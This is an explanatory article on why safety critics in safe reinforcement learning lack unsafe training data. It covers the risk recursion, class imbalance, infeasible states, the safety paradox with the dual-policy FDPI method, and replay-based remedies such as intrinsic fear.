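# Scarcity of unsafe experience for training safety critics in reinforcement learning

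## What a safety critic is and why it needs to see failures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment (a robot's joint angles and speed, say, or a car's position on a road), takes an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Over many trials, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. No one tells the agent beforehand which actions are good, so it has to try a wide range of them, a process called exploration.

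A bad action can have serious consequences on a physical machine, unlike in a video game. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, a person has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back, and the robot gathers no experience until then. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a constraint, so that the agent should earn as much reward as it can while staying out of certain states. A state that breaks the constraint, such as a robot lying on the floor or a car touching a wall, is an unsafe state, and entering one is a constraint violation. The engineer marks unsafe states with a cost c = 1 and all other states with c = 0.

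A policy may respect the constraint fairly well by the end of training but have broken it thousands of times along the way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this on a simulated task in which a small robot must reach a goal without entering marked hazard areas. A standard algorithm that ignores the constraint violated it 12,375 times during training. A second algorithm, which penalises risk, had a violation rate of 5.5% in testing, but it had violated the constraint 5,739 times during training. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping the number of violations during training low.

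Avoiding unsafe states during training is hard because the agent learns by exploring. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that heavy penalties for early violations can leave an agent stuck in overly cautious behaviour that keeps it away from high-reward regions. According to *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), it is next to impossible for an agent that starts with no model of its environment to avoid violations completely while it learns.

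### The critic's equation

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes heavy use of critics, learned functions that estimate how much future reward an action will bring. A safety critic has the same form and estimates future violations instead. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes it as a common technique, especially among methods that modify how the agent explores. Its input is a state s and an action a, and its output, Q_risk(s, a), is the discounted probability that the agent will violate the constraint later if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Thananjeyan and colleagues define it by a recursion:

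Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is the cost of the current state s, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy. The discount γ is between 0 and 1. If s is unsafe, then c = 1, the second term vanishes and the value is 1. There is no future to add because the episode ends at a violation. If s is safe, then c = 0 and the value is γ times the average value one step later. With γ = 1, the result is the probability of a violation at some point. With a smaller γ, later violations count for less.

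The recursion is needed because danger usually comes before damage. A plain classifier could learn to recognise a fallen robot, but *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), which uses the same recursion, notes that an estimate of cumulative future failure has to take later time steps into account. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) observes that a walking robot's scuffed foot or clumsy recovery step may cause no violation at that moment but leave the robot unable to recover a few steps later. The engineer only has to label whether the robot has fallen, and the recursion passes that information back to the states that led to the fall.

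Training uses records of single steps, called transitions. Each contains a state, the action taken in it, the next state, and the cost. The program stores transitions in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it. For each transition in a batch, it computes a target, the right-hand side of the equation, using the critic's current output for the next state and action. It then adjusts the critic so that its output for (s, a) moves towards the target. Using the critic's own predictions in its targets is called bootstrapping, and it matters a great deal when data are missing.

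Before the agent acts, the program uses the trained critic to compute Q_risk for the proposed action, and blocks the action if the value exceeds a risk threshold, ε. Methods differ in how they replace a blocked action. In *Recovery RL*, a second policy, trained to minimise risk, takes over for that step. Srinivasan and colleagues sample several candidate actions, discard those above the threshold, and use the least risky one if none passes. A higher ε allows more risk. In Srinivasan and colleagues' simulation with two lava pits, the agent went straight between the pits at ε = 0.2 and took the long way round at ε = 0.05.

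Even where any violation is intolerable, a threshold of zero is impractical because a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) trains a close relative of the safety critic called a feasibility function, finds its values positive almost everywhere for this reason, and counts anything up to 0.1 as acceptable. With γ = 0.9, a threshold of 0.1 blocks an action that is certain to lead to a violation 21 steps later (0.9 to the power 21 is about 0.109) but allows one that is certain to lead to a violation after 22 steps (about 0.098). Every method of this kind therefore depends on estimating fairly small numbers accurately.

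### A chain with its last link removed

Suppose an agent moves through four states in the order D, C, B, A, with only one action available, and A is a violation. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value is 1 at A, 0.9 at B, 0.81 at C and 0.729 at D. A critic that starts at zero everywhere and updates all four states together needs four rounds to learn these values. The first round sets A to 1, the second sets B to 0.9, and each later round reaches one state further back. All four values come from the one record of the violation (c = 1).

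Without that record, the remaining transitions (D to C, C to B and B to A) all have c = 0. A critic that outputs zero everywhere then has a target of 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 for each transition, so its error is zero. It would let the agent proceed to the violation, and no quantity that the training program computes would reveal the problem.

Zero is not the only perfect fit, however. The target for B depends on the critic's output at A, and no record pins that output down. Whatever the network happens to produce there spreads up the chain:

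| State | Correct value | A deleted, critic outputs 0 there | A deleted, critic outputs 0.5 there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (violation) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B (one step before) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C (two steps before) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 |
| D (three steps before) | 0.729 | 0 | 0.365 |

Both right-hand columns match the surviving data exactly. So at the edge of the data the critic learns from a guess, which may be too low or too high. Low guesses are probably more common because every recorded state nearby has c = 0, but this is not guaranteed.

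The critic's training target uses its own estimate for the action the policy would take next, but the data may contain no example of that action in that state. Zhang and colleagues warn that errors in such estimates accumulate, because each target depends on the critic's estimate for the next step. They train their critic without evaluating it on actions missing from the data.

The chain gives a precise reason for an early remark by Srinivasan and colleagues that learning and safety seem at odds because "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states". They meant this as a first impression, and they got around the problem by letting the agent fail in a setting where failure does no harm. Even so, the critic needs examples with c = 1 from some source.

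### Too few failures

Most real datasets contain some violations, but very few. Suppose a buffer holds a million transitions, of which a thousand (0.1%) are unsafe. If each training batch is a random draw of 256 transitions, the chance that it contains no unsafe ones is 0.999 to the power 256, or about 77%. Roughly three in four updates therefore adjust the critic without any examples of the violations it is meant to predict.

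Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. A classifier that always answers "safe" is right 99.9% of the time on this buffer. If the policy improves until only 0.01% of transitions are unsafe, the same useless classifier reaches 99.99% accuracy, and the share of batches without a failure rises to about 97%. Such lopsided data is called class imbalance. In most applications the imbalance is fixed, but here it grows worse as the agent improves. Yang and colleagues prove, for their feasibility function, that the bound on the estimation error grows as violating samples become rarer.

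Ju and colleagues describe how, over a long training run, the data contain more safe samples as the policy improves, and the predictor overfits to the current stage of training and forgets kinds of failure it learned earlier. This is easy to overlook because the agent rarely fails at that stage. It becomes apparent when a push, an unfamiliar slope or a change of policy brings the old situation back.

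Besides violations, states at the margin of safety are scarce. *Real-DRL* (2025), which deals with learning on physical machines, notes that the machine seldom visits these states in normal operation and that uniform random sampling cannot guarantee enough of them in a batch.

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), several baseline methods had to visit an unsafe state before they could ask a person to label it, and they tended not to visit any. As a result, they did not learn to recognise unsafe states, and the agents trained with them often ended up in the trap region of a simple two-dimensional navigation task. The learned function was a reward model rather than a safety critic, so the result applies to critics only by analogy, but the problem in both cases is a lack of unsafe examples.

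### Many failures of one kind

Replaying the thousand failures more often would raise their share of each training batch, but it would not add any new ones. The number of failures is separate from coverage, which is how much of the relevant range of states and actions the data contain. A buffer can hold many violations and still lack examples of most ways to fail.

Zhang and colleagues trained their critic on two million transitions. One million came from the replay buffer of an agent trained in the ordinary way. They found that the failures in it tended to resemble one another, which is expected because an agent that has settled into one way of moving will mostly crash in one way. They collected the second million from an agent that acted at random, solely to make the failures more varied. Their paper reports no comparison with and without the random half, so it is unclear how much the variety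 helped.

A less obvious gap in the data appears when they come from the wrong policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) considers a robot that handles a bag on a table. A policy trained only to avoid failure may never grasp the bag. A critic trained on that policy's experience gives a good estimate of how far the policy can stay from failure, but in use it has to judge the actions of a different policy, one that is trying to complete the task and may try to drag the bag along the table. The training data contain hardly any such actions, and collecting more data from the cautious policy would not help.

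The third and most damaging gap is in the last moments when a violation could still be prevented.

### Where avoidance stops being possible

A wheeled robot that rolls towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared needs half a metre to stop. When it is 30 centimetres from the wall, it has touched nothing, so c = 0, but it can no longer avoid the collision. This state is infeasible, meaning that it is not yet unsafe but no policy can avoid a violation from it. At 1 metre per second, the robot would need only 12.5 centimetres to stop, so it could still stop in time from the same distance.

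The constraint boundary separates states from which a violation can still be avoided from states from which it cannot. For this robot, the boundary is a curve that relates distance to speed, and it lies well short of the wall. The cost label changes at the wall, so an engineer can write it down without knowing anything about the brakes. The critic's real task is to find the boundary, whose position depends on the dynamics.

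Authors use different names for states from which an agent cannot avoid failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls them irrecoverable states, and Zhang and colleagues call them dead ends. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, borrow the word "unviable" from control theory and count unsafe states as unviable too. Their examples are a robot that has stumbled past recovery but is not yet on the ground, and a car on a slope whose engine is too weak to climb back. They also note that the literature uses "safe state" inconsistently, sometimes for any state that does not violate the constraint and sometimes only for states from which the agent can stay out of trouble. To account for randomness in the environment, they define viability by whether some policy can stay out of unsafe states for a given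 number of steps with a given high probability.

A critic can locate the boundary only if violations follow infeasible states fairly quickly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* explicitly assumes that a violation follows any infeasible state within a fixed number of steps H. Zhang and colleagues use this assumption to set a threshold ε on the critic's score. They assign the cost to the step that enters the unsafe state, so in a deterministic environment any action that leads to an infeasible state scores at least γ^H. Setting ε to γ^H, which is about 0.35 for γ = 0.9 and H = 10, keeps the agent out of infeasible states. The proof assumes an exact critic, which a shortage of failures rules out.

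A critic's value also depends on which policy it evaluates. In the equation above, a′ is the action of a particular policy, so a high value may mean that no policy could avoid the crash, or only that this one would not. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a learner who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. A critic that evaluates the learner's own policy will mark those roads as off limits, and the learner then never gathers the experience that would correct the mistake. They therefore evaluate a separate recovery policy trained only to stay safe. The better that policy is, the closer the critic's boundary comes to the true constraint boundary. *Recovery RL* and Yang and colleagues define safety for a given policy, so their safe regions are smaller than the largest possible one.

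A log with many failures can still lack the data a safety critic needs. Suppose it contains a thousand collisions with a wall, all at full speed and without braking. The critic can learn that driving into walls ends badly, but not the distance at which braking would still have worked. To learn that, it needs attempts to brake at various speeds and distances, some of which succeed and some of which come too late. Near misses are as useful as crashes here, and a cautious agent produces few of either.

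Even when the data includes dangerous moments, they may not be labeled as dangerous. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) used a highway driving simulator to test a baseline that had cost only at the final unsafe moment. The baseline assigned near-zero cost to other states, including some in which the car was already dangerously close to other vehicles.

The hardest case is a log in which a supervisor has prevented every failure. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. While a robot gathers data, a supervisor stops it whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The recording ends in a state that satisfies the constraint, but the robot's momentum would have caused a collision within moments if the supervisor had not stepped in. Every state in the log has c =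 0, and Xue and colleagues write that existing methods often treat such data as uniformly safe.

If the training program treats the end of the recording as a normal end of the episode, the equation includes no future risk after the last state and sets its target to exactly zero. The critic then trains on the most dangerous state in the log as an example of safety. If the program bootstraps past the end instead, it needs the critic's output for a next state that no one recorded, so the chain is still missing a link. In both cases, the log doesn't show that the robot could not have stopped by itself from the last state.

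## Why a safer policy can make its own safety critic worse

An agent that learns to avoid crashes produces a log with almost no failures, much like one from an agent whose supervisor steps in before every crash. Yang and colleagues call the consequence the safety paradox. As a policy becomes safer, it violates the constraint less often, so its training data contain fewer violations and the critic's estimates get worse. Since the policy depends on those estimates to stay safe, it can start violating the constraint again.

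Ordinary reinforcement learning often suffers from a shortage of rewards, but that shortage ends as the policy improves, whereas violations become scarce. A robot that earns a reward only for opening a door may go a long time without one, but once it has opened the door a few times, it opens it more often and rewards become common.

Simulation experiments and two theorems about the critic's error support the paradox. The experiments are the stronger evidence.

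### What the critic estimates

Let N be the number of steps until the first violation when the agent starts in state s and follows a given policy. The feasibility function in the paper is the expected value of γ to the power N:

F(s) = E[γ^N]

With the critics' discount of γ = 0.97, γ^N is 0.97^10, or about 0.74, for a violation 10 steps away and about 0.10 for one 75 steps away. If the agent never commits a violation, N is infinite and γ^N is 0. A state from which half of all attempts end in a violation after 10 steps and the other half never do therefore has F of about 0.37.

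This is the safety critic from the previous section under another name. F satisfies the same recursion as Q_risk, and the algorithm trains a version of F, G(s, a), that also takes the first action as an input, which makes it identical to Q_risk. In the paper, E[γ^N] is called the constraint decay function and is treated as one example of a wider family.

In the paper, a state is feasible for a policy if the policy has no chance of reaching a violation from it, and infeasible otherwise.

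### Theorem 1: a bound on the error

The first theorem concerns the simplest way to estimate F(s), called Monte Carlo estimation. The program starts the agent in s, lets it follow its policy until it violates the constraint, and records N. It does this K times and averages the K values of γ^N. If N has mean μ and variance σ², the expected relative error of that average is at most

|ln γ| · σ / √K + (ln γ)² · σ² / γ^μ

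The part with √K is a sampling term, which shrinks as the program runs more attempts. The other part is a curvature term, which does not depend on K. Both grow with the variance of N, and the curvature term also grows with the mean, because γ^μ shrinks as μ rises. Yang and colleagues treat K as constant throughout training because it is related to the batch size, so in their analysis only μ and σ² change as the policy improves.

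Because γ^N is convex in N, the average of γ^N differs from γ raised to the average N. The proof handles this with two simpler quantities, γ^μ and γ raised to the sample average of N. It uses Taylor expansions to bound three gaps in terms of σ: from the estimate to γ raised to the sample average, from that quantity to γ^μ, and from γ^μ to the true F. The sum of these bounds limits the total error. The relative error is the total error divided by F, and convexity ensures that F is at least γ^μ, so dividing by γ^μ instead still gives a valid upper bound.

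### Theorem 2: safer policies fail at less predictable times

A safer policy takes longer to fail on average, and the second theorem gives conditions under which its time to failure also varies more.

The paper uses a distance D(s) to violation, such as the metres to the nearest obstacle or the margin below a speed limit. One policy is safer than another in a given state if its next step is less likely to reduce D. The paper assumes that D can change only by a limited amount in one step, so an agent far from a violation must pass through a series of stages to reach one. It also assumes that, far from a violation, the time the agent needs for the next stage is only weakly correlated with the time it needs for all the later ones.

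The proof first compares two distances under the same policy. From the greater distance, the agent has an extra stage to cross, and the time this takes adds variance. A weak correlation with the later stages cannot cancel the added variance, so variance increases with distance.

Now suppose the policy's action changes in a single state, making the agent less likely to move towards the violation. This raises the variance in two ways. The agent more often lands farther away, where the variance is larger. Its direction also becomes harder to predict. If it moves closer with probability p, the uncertainty about its direction is proportional to p(1 − p), which increases as p falls from 1 to one half. The theorem therefore requires p to be at least one half under both policies.

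The argument extends to a whole policy by repeating the change state by state, but this step is less rigorous than the others. It relies on the claim that changing the action in one state leaves the variance in all other states unchanged. But an agent that starts elsewhere may pass through the altered state later, which changes its time to failure too. The conclusion may well hold in general, and it does hold in the example below, where exact formulas are available.

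### Ten steps from the edge

Yang and colleagues use a random walk as an illustration. An agent starts 10 places from a violation, and at each step it moves one place closer with probability p or one place farther away with probability 1 − p.

The expected number of steps to get one place closer is 1/(2p − 1), with variance 4p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)³. The ten stages needed to move ten places are independent, so their means and variances add. At p = 0.9 the walk takes 12.5 steps on average, with a variance of about 7. At p = 0.6 the mean is four times as large, at 50 steps, and the variance is about 170 times as large, at 1,200. If the agent returns to the start after each violation, the share of violating samples drops from 8% to 2%.

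With γ = 0.99 and K = 256, the bound in Theorem 1 is about 0.25% for the riskier policy and about 22% for the safer one.

The paper's worked example gives different variances because it uses the wrong factor. It writes the total time as N = L·M, where L is the number of places and M is the time for one place, and then multiplies the variance of M by L². The total is the sum of ten separate random times, so the factor should be L. L² would be right if one random time were multiplied by ten. The published formula gives variances of 70 and 12,000 instead of 7 and 1,200, which would make the bounds 1.3% and 207%. With the correct factor, the variance still rises steeply as p falls towards one half.

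### The bound and the actual error

An upper bound on an error can rise while the error itself stays small. For the random walk, we can calculate the actual error and compare it with the bound.

UC Davis' *First Passage of a One-Dimensional Random Walker* derives the expected value of t^N for a walker one place from its goal:

Φ(t) = (1 − √(1 − 4p(1 − p)t²)) / (2(1 − p)t)

The true F from ten places away is Φ(γ)^10. Replacing γ with γ² in this formula gives the expected square of γ^N, which we use to calculate the spread of the Monte Carlo estimate. The table shows the results for γ = 0.99 and K = 256. The actual error in the table is the root-mean-square error, which is never smaller than the mean error that Theorem 1 bounds.

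| Chance of moving closer, p | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ever violating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Mean steps to violation | 12.5 | 50 | infinite | infinite |
| True value of F | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.011 |
| Bound on relative error | 0.25% | 22% | none | none |
| Actual relative error | 0.16% | 1.7% | 7.1% | 49% |

From p = 0.9 to p = 0.6, the actual error grows about tenfold and the bound about ninetyfold. Nearly all of the difference comes from the curvature term, which accounts for 20 of the 22 percentage points. This term does not shrink as K grows, although the true error of a Monte Carlo average goes to zero. It is a by-product of the proof, which adds three gaps together even though two of them come from the same curvature and cancel each other out with many samples. At the discount of 0.97 used in the experiments, the actual error for p = 0.6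 is about 4%, but the bound is above 500%, which is more than the 100% relative error of an estimator that always outputs zero.

Theorem 1 does not cover the two right-hand columns. It assumes that N has a finite mean and variance, so the policy must be certain to violate eventually. *Simple random walk* (Alm, 2002) gives the chance of ever reaching the edge from k places away as (p/(1 − p))^k when p is below one half. For p = 0.4 and ten places, that chance is 1.7%, and N is infinite in the other 98.3% of cases. The state is still infeasible for this policy by the paper's definition, because a violation is possible. The theory therefore leaves out policies that usually succeed and occasionally fail, which are the ones an engineer would hope to have by the end of training.

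For those policies the actual relative error is much larger. At p = 0.4, only four or five of the 256 attempts are likely to contain a violation, and the estimate depends entirely on them. This shortage of failures to average supports the paradox more directly than the theorem does, and explains it more simply.

The error is less alarming in absolute terms. The algorithm compares the critic's output with a cutoff of 0.1, and an estimate of 0.011 that is typically off by 0.005 is still far below it. The typical error of an average of 256 numbers between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.03, whatever the policy. With 256 complete attempts from the same state, a safer policy would rarely push the critic's estimate to the wrong side of the cutoff.

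In real training the critic gets far fewer than 256 complete attempts from one state, because a robot with continuous joint angles and speeds almost never returns to exactly the same state. K also changes with p if the total number of steps is fixed. At p = 0.9, 256 walks take about 3,200 steps. At p = 0.6, the same 3,200 steps are enough for only about 64 walks, which raises the actual error from 1.7% to 3.3%.

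### Bootstrapped estimates

Critics used in practice bootstrap instead of waiting for complete attempts. The theorems assume Monte Carlo estimates, which do require complete attempts, because according to the paper, bootstrapping makes the error hard to analyse.

In an appendix they argue that the result also holds for bootstrapped targets. If the first violation is N steps away now, it is N − 1 steps away from the next state, and subtracting 1 leaves the variance unchanged. So a safer policy also has a larger variance of N at the next state. They conclude that the value at the next state varies more, and so does the bootstrapped target, which contains this value.

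This argument skips a step, because F for a given next state is an average over everything that could happen afterwards, so it is a fixed number however widely N varies. The target varies only because the agent may land in different next states. The conclusion still holds in the random walk. With γ = 0.99, even if the critic is exact, the random direction of the next move spreads the target by about 0.7% of the value at p = 0.9 and about 4.4% at p = 0.6.

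The appendix does not deal with the critic's own errors, which each target passes on to the state before. In the four-state chain of the previous section, a critic without a record of the violation fits its data perfectly and is still wrong everywhere. Greater variance in N does not cause that failure. A safer policy makes it more likely by leaving fewer violations to anchor the chain of targets, and it also puts longer stretches of safe states between an early decision and its consequences. This seems to explain the paradox in practice better than the theorems do, although the paper contains no proof of it.

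The paper also extends the argument to critics that estimate the discounted sum of all future costs, a common alternative. It cuts a trajectory after each violation, so each segment contributes one γ^N term, and the bound on each term rises as violations become rarer.

### A policy that fails on purpose

Yang and colleagues conclude that the only solution is to collect more violating samples. Replaying stored failures more often does not produce new ones (see the next section). Their algorithm, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), trains a second policy to violate the constraint. They call this second policy the dual policy and the one meant for use the primal policy.

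The dual policy has its own critic, G_d(s, a), which estimates E[γ^N] under that policy. Training adjusts the dual policy to maximise G_d. Since γ^N is larger when N is smaller, this pushes the policy to cause a violation as soon as it can.

Without a constraint, the dual policy would drive straight into the nearest hazard from every starting point. The primal policy needs examples of mistakes that it might make, so the method limits how far the two policies may differ. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two policies give to the same action. A penalty weight rises when the divergence is above a limit and falls when it is below. The limit applies to both the divergence from dual to primal and the divergence from primal to dual.

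Each iteration of training then runs as follows:

1. The primal policy takes one step in its own copy of the environment, and the program stores the transition in the replay buffer.
2. The program checks the running average of the share of states that the primal critic rates as feasible, meaning that its output is at most 0.1.
3. If that share is above 95%, the dual policy takes the iteration's other step. Otherwise the primal policy takes it as well.
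4. The program draws a batch of 256 transitions from the buffer and updates both safety critics, the reward critic and both policies.

The dual policy therefore collects none of the new data while the primal policy still fails often, and half once the primal policy has become safe. The total number of steps is the same as for the baseline algorithms.

The rule for updating the primal policy comes from feasible policy iteration (FPI), which Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Where the critic rates an action as feasible, the update raises the expected reward. Elsewhere, it ignores reward and lowers the estimated risk. The policy therefore pursues reward where it should be escaping danger if the critic underestimates risk, and gives up reward unnecessarily if the critic overestimates it.

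### Weighting the mixed data

Half of the new data comes from a deliberately unsafe policy, so a critic trained on it directly would estimate the risk of a mixture of two policies. The method corrects for this with importance sampling, weighting each sample by how much more or less likely it would have been under the primal policy.

For a single action, the weight is the primal policy's probability of the action divided by the dual policy's. The state also needs a weight, because the dual policy reaches states that the primal policy rarely visits. Computing the state's weight exactly would require a sum over every possible route to that state. The method instead uses only the route the agent took, and multiplies the ratios for all the actions from the start of the episode.

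With perfect weights, violations would make up the same share of the weighted data as when the primal policy acts alone, but the estimate would be more reliable. Suppose the primal policy makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 episodes and the dual policy makes it once in 10. In 1,000 episodes, the primal policy has a 37% chance of never making the mistake. The dual policy makes it about 100 times, and each example gets a weight of about 1/100. The total weight is about 1, the same as for the one example expected from the primal policy, but the dual policy's data almost always includes the mistake.

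Long products of ratios can shrink toward zero. If the primal policy is half as likely as the dual policy to take each of ten actions, the weight is 1/1,024. According to the paper, the limit on KL divergence prevents this collapse. However, the limit is 5.0 per state, and if the policies were that far apart at every step, a typical weight would shrink by a factor of about 150 per step, to around 10^−22 after ten steps. Either the two policies stay much closer than the limit requires, or violations late in an episode contribute almost nothing. The paper reports no measurements of the weights that would show which is the case.

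### Results on 14 simulated tasks

The tests use Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. Eight of the 14 environments have a simple robot, either a point or a car, that must reach a goal, push an object, press a button or drive in a circle. The other six have walking, hopping or swimming robots with a speed limit. Each algorithm ran five times on each environment, with a different random seed and two million steps per run. The most informative comparison is with FPI, the same algorithm without the dual policy.

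Without the dual policy, violating samples made up less than 1% of the buffer in nearly all environments during the last tenth of training. With it, their share was about ten times larger in most environments. The buffer holds two million transitions, as many as a whole run produces, so the share without the dual policy is small even though it includes failures from the beginning of training. Many of those early failures are mistakes made by an untrained policy.

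If violations make up 0.5% of the buffer, about 28% of batches of 256 contain none. If they make up 5%, almost every batch contains at least one.

The paper compares each critic's output with values computed from recorded trajectories, using 100,000 states collected after training in four environments (the goal and push tasks for both robots). The errors cluster tightly and symmetrically around zero with the dual policy and are more spread out without it. This is the paper's most direct test of the paradox, but it shows only histograms, with no average error, and does not state clearly whether both critics were scored on the same states. That matters because a safer policy visits more states whose true value is close to zero, and those may be easier to get right.

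The policies' behaviour is consistent with this explanation. FPI's violations were still spiking at the end of training, while FDPI's stayed close to zero. The paper gives exact figures for five of the 14 environments, averaged over the last tenth of training. Cost is the number of violating steps per episode, and return is the total reward per episode.

| Environment | Cost, FPI | Cost, FDPI | Return, FPI | Return, FDPI |
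|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 0.61 ± 0.24 | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| Point robot, push | 0.78 ± 0.52 | 0.44 ± 0.67 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |
| Walker2d, speed limit | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |

Results on the goal task improved clearly. In the push task, the spread between runs is larger than the difference, and a simpler baseline that subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation did about as well (0.38 ± 0.27). HalfCheetah and Walker2d had almost no violations to remove. Averaged over all 14 environments, FDPI had the lowest cost of the algorithms in the main comparison and nearly the same return as FPI, which had the highest return.

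Extra failures help only if they resemble failures that the primal policy could commit. The paper also tested different settings in eight environments, with scores scaled so that a standard algorithm that ignores the constraint gets a cost of 1. Switching the dual policy on earlier, when 90% of states are feasible, lowered the average cost from 0.003 to 0.001. Switching it on at 50% raised the cost to 0.020, and the paper suggests this may be because the mixed data had then drifted too far from the primal policy's own. Loosening the KL limit from 5 to 10 raised the average cost to 0.060. In the car's push task, it raised the cost from 0.016 to 0.387 and cut the return from 0.934 to 0.021.

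The paper argues that prioritised replay and other methods that reuse stored failures cannot break the cycle, but it does not compare against any of them. Its experiments show that adding a policy that violates on purpose helps, but they do not show that these methods would have failed on the same tasks.

### Only where failure is free

The dual policy produces more violations during training, whereas safe exploration is meant to reduce them. If the share of violating samples in a two-million-step run rises from 0.5% to 5%, the agent violates the constraint on 100,000 steps instead of 10,000.

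Yang and colleagues accept this. They distinguish between training in a simulator and training in the real world from the start. With a simulator, only the finished policy, which is then used in the real world, has to be safe, and they place FDPI and all the algorithms they tested in this category. For training in the real world, they suggest combining their method with techniques that use a known or learned model of the environment. The agent would then be allowed to violate the constraint only inside the model, and the real data it collects would improve the model. They have not tested this combination.

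## Reusing the few failures already recorded

An engineer who cannot allow more violations can still make better use of those already recorded. The training program can keep them for longer, sample them more often, or train a separate model on them. None of these methods requires further interaction with the environment.

The idea of reusing recorded failures goes back to a fault in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues described in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). A DQN is a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Its replay buffer has a limited size, so new transitions replace old ones. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, records of it leave the buffer, and no training data remains to keep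 the estimates for those states low. Later updates shift the estimates until the agent repeats the mistake. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it leaves the buffer along with the transition.

Lipton and colleagues showed this with a toy problem called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right each turn, plus some random noise. The reward is the player's position, but the player falls off beyond 1. The solution is to move left above a certain height and right below it. A DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right.

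An experiment in *Trial without Error* (2017) supports the explanation. An overseer blocked an agent's catastrophic actions, and the experimenters counted how often the agent still attempted them. Removing the randomness from the agent's choice of action did not make the attempts less frequent, but setting the learning rate to zero did. In an ordinary agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and three in ten.

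### A separate model of danger

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. After each catastrophe, the program puts the k states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. It trains the fear model on batches drawn half from the danger buffer, labeled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labeled 0. The danger buffer keeps every state, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. The program subtracts the fear model's output, multiplied by a weight, from the DQN's training target.

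With this addition, every agent on Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. On the Atari game Asteroids, the agents had fewer catastrophes and higher scores, and on Seaquest they scored higher but died about as often. The addition provably lowers the best achievable average reward by at most its weight times the probability that an optimal policy visits danger states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weight for Adventure Seeker was 40, so the bound is uninformative there unless that probability is below 2.5%.

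Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling the catastrophic states more often for the DQN, without a fear model, and saw no improvement. They concluded that the danger zone was necessary. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, they began with a small danger zone width, k. Some runs went well, but in the bad ones the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole, so they settled on k = 20. With a small k, nearly all the danger examples are infeasible states, which don't show where a correction would still have worked.

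Later work has varied what the program does with its memory of failures:

- *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps. The program stored the starting states of failed episodes and sometimes began new episodes from them. The agent navigated more cautiously, but its average reward did not rise.
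- *Look Before You Leap* (2021) splits the replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts and draws the unsafe part more often, to prevent forgetting.
- *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses stored unsafe states to add an extra cost wherever the agent comes near them, which raises the critic's estimates there.
- *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies the same idea to language models and stores the openings of unsafe chains of reasoning for further training.

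Prioritised replay, a more general method, draws each transition with a probability that depends on the critic's current error on it. Suppose a buffer of a million transitions contains 1,000 unsafe ones, and the critic's error is about 1 on the unsafe transitions and 0.01 on the rest. If the chance of a draw is proportional to the error, unsafe transitions make up about 9% of each batch instead of 0.1%. Their share falls as the critic learns them. Prioritised replay cannot make up for a missing record of a violation, because a critic that outputs zero everywhere has no error on the transitions that led to the violation.

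### Two buffers and a fixed ratio

Ju and colleagues recently used split buffers to train a receding-horizon critic in simulation for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The critic is a classifier that predicts whether the robot will get through the next H steps without a fall or other terminal event, and it doesn't use the recursion for Q_risk. After each rollout, the program labels every state 1 if no such event follows within H steps and 0 otherwise. It stores the states labelled 1 in a safe buffer and the rest in an unsafe buffer.

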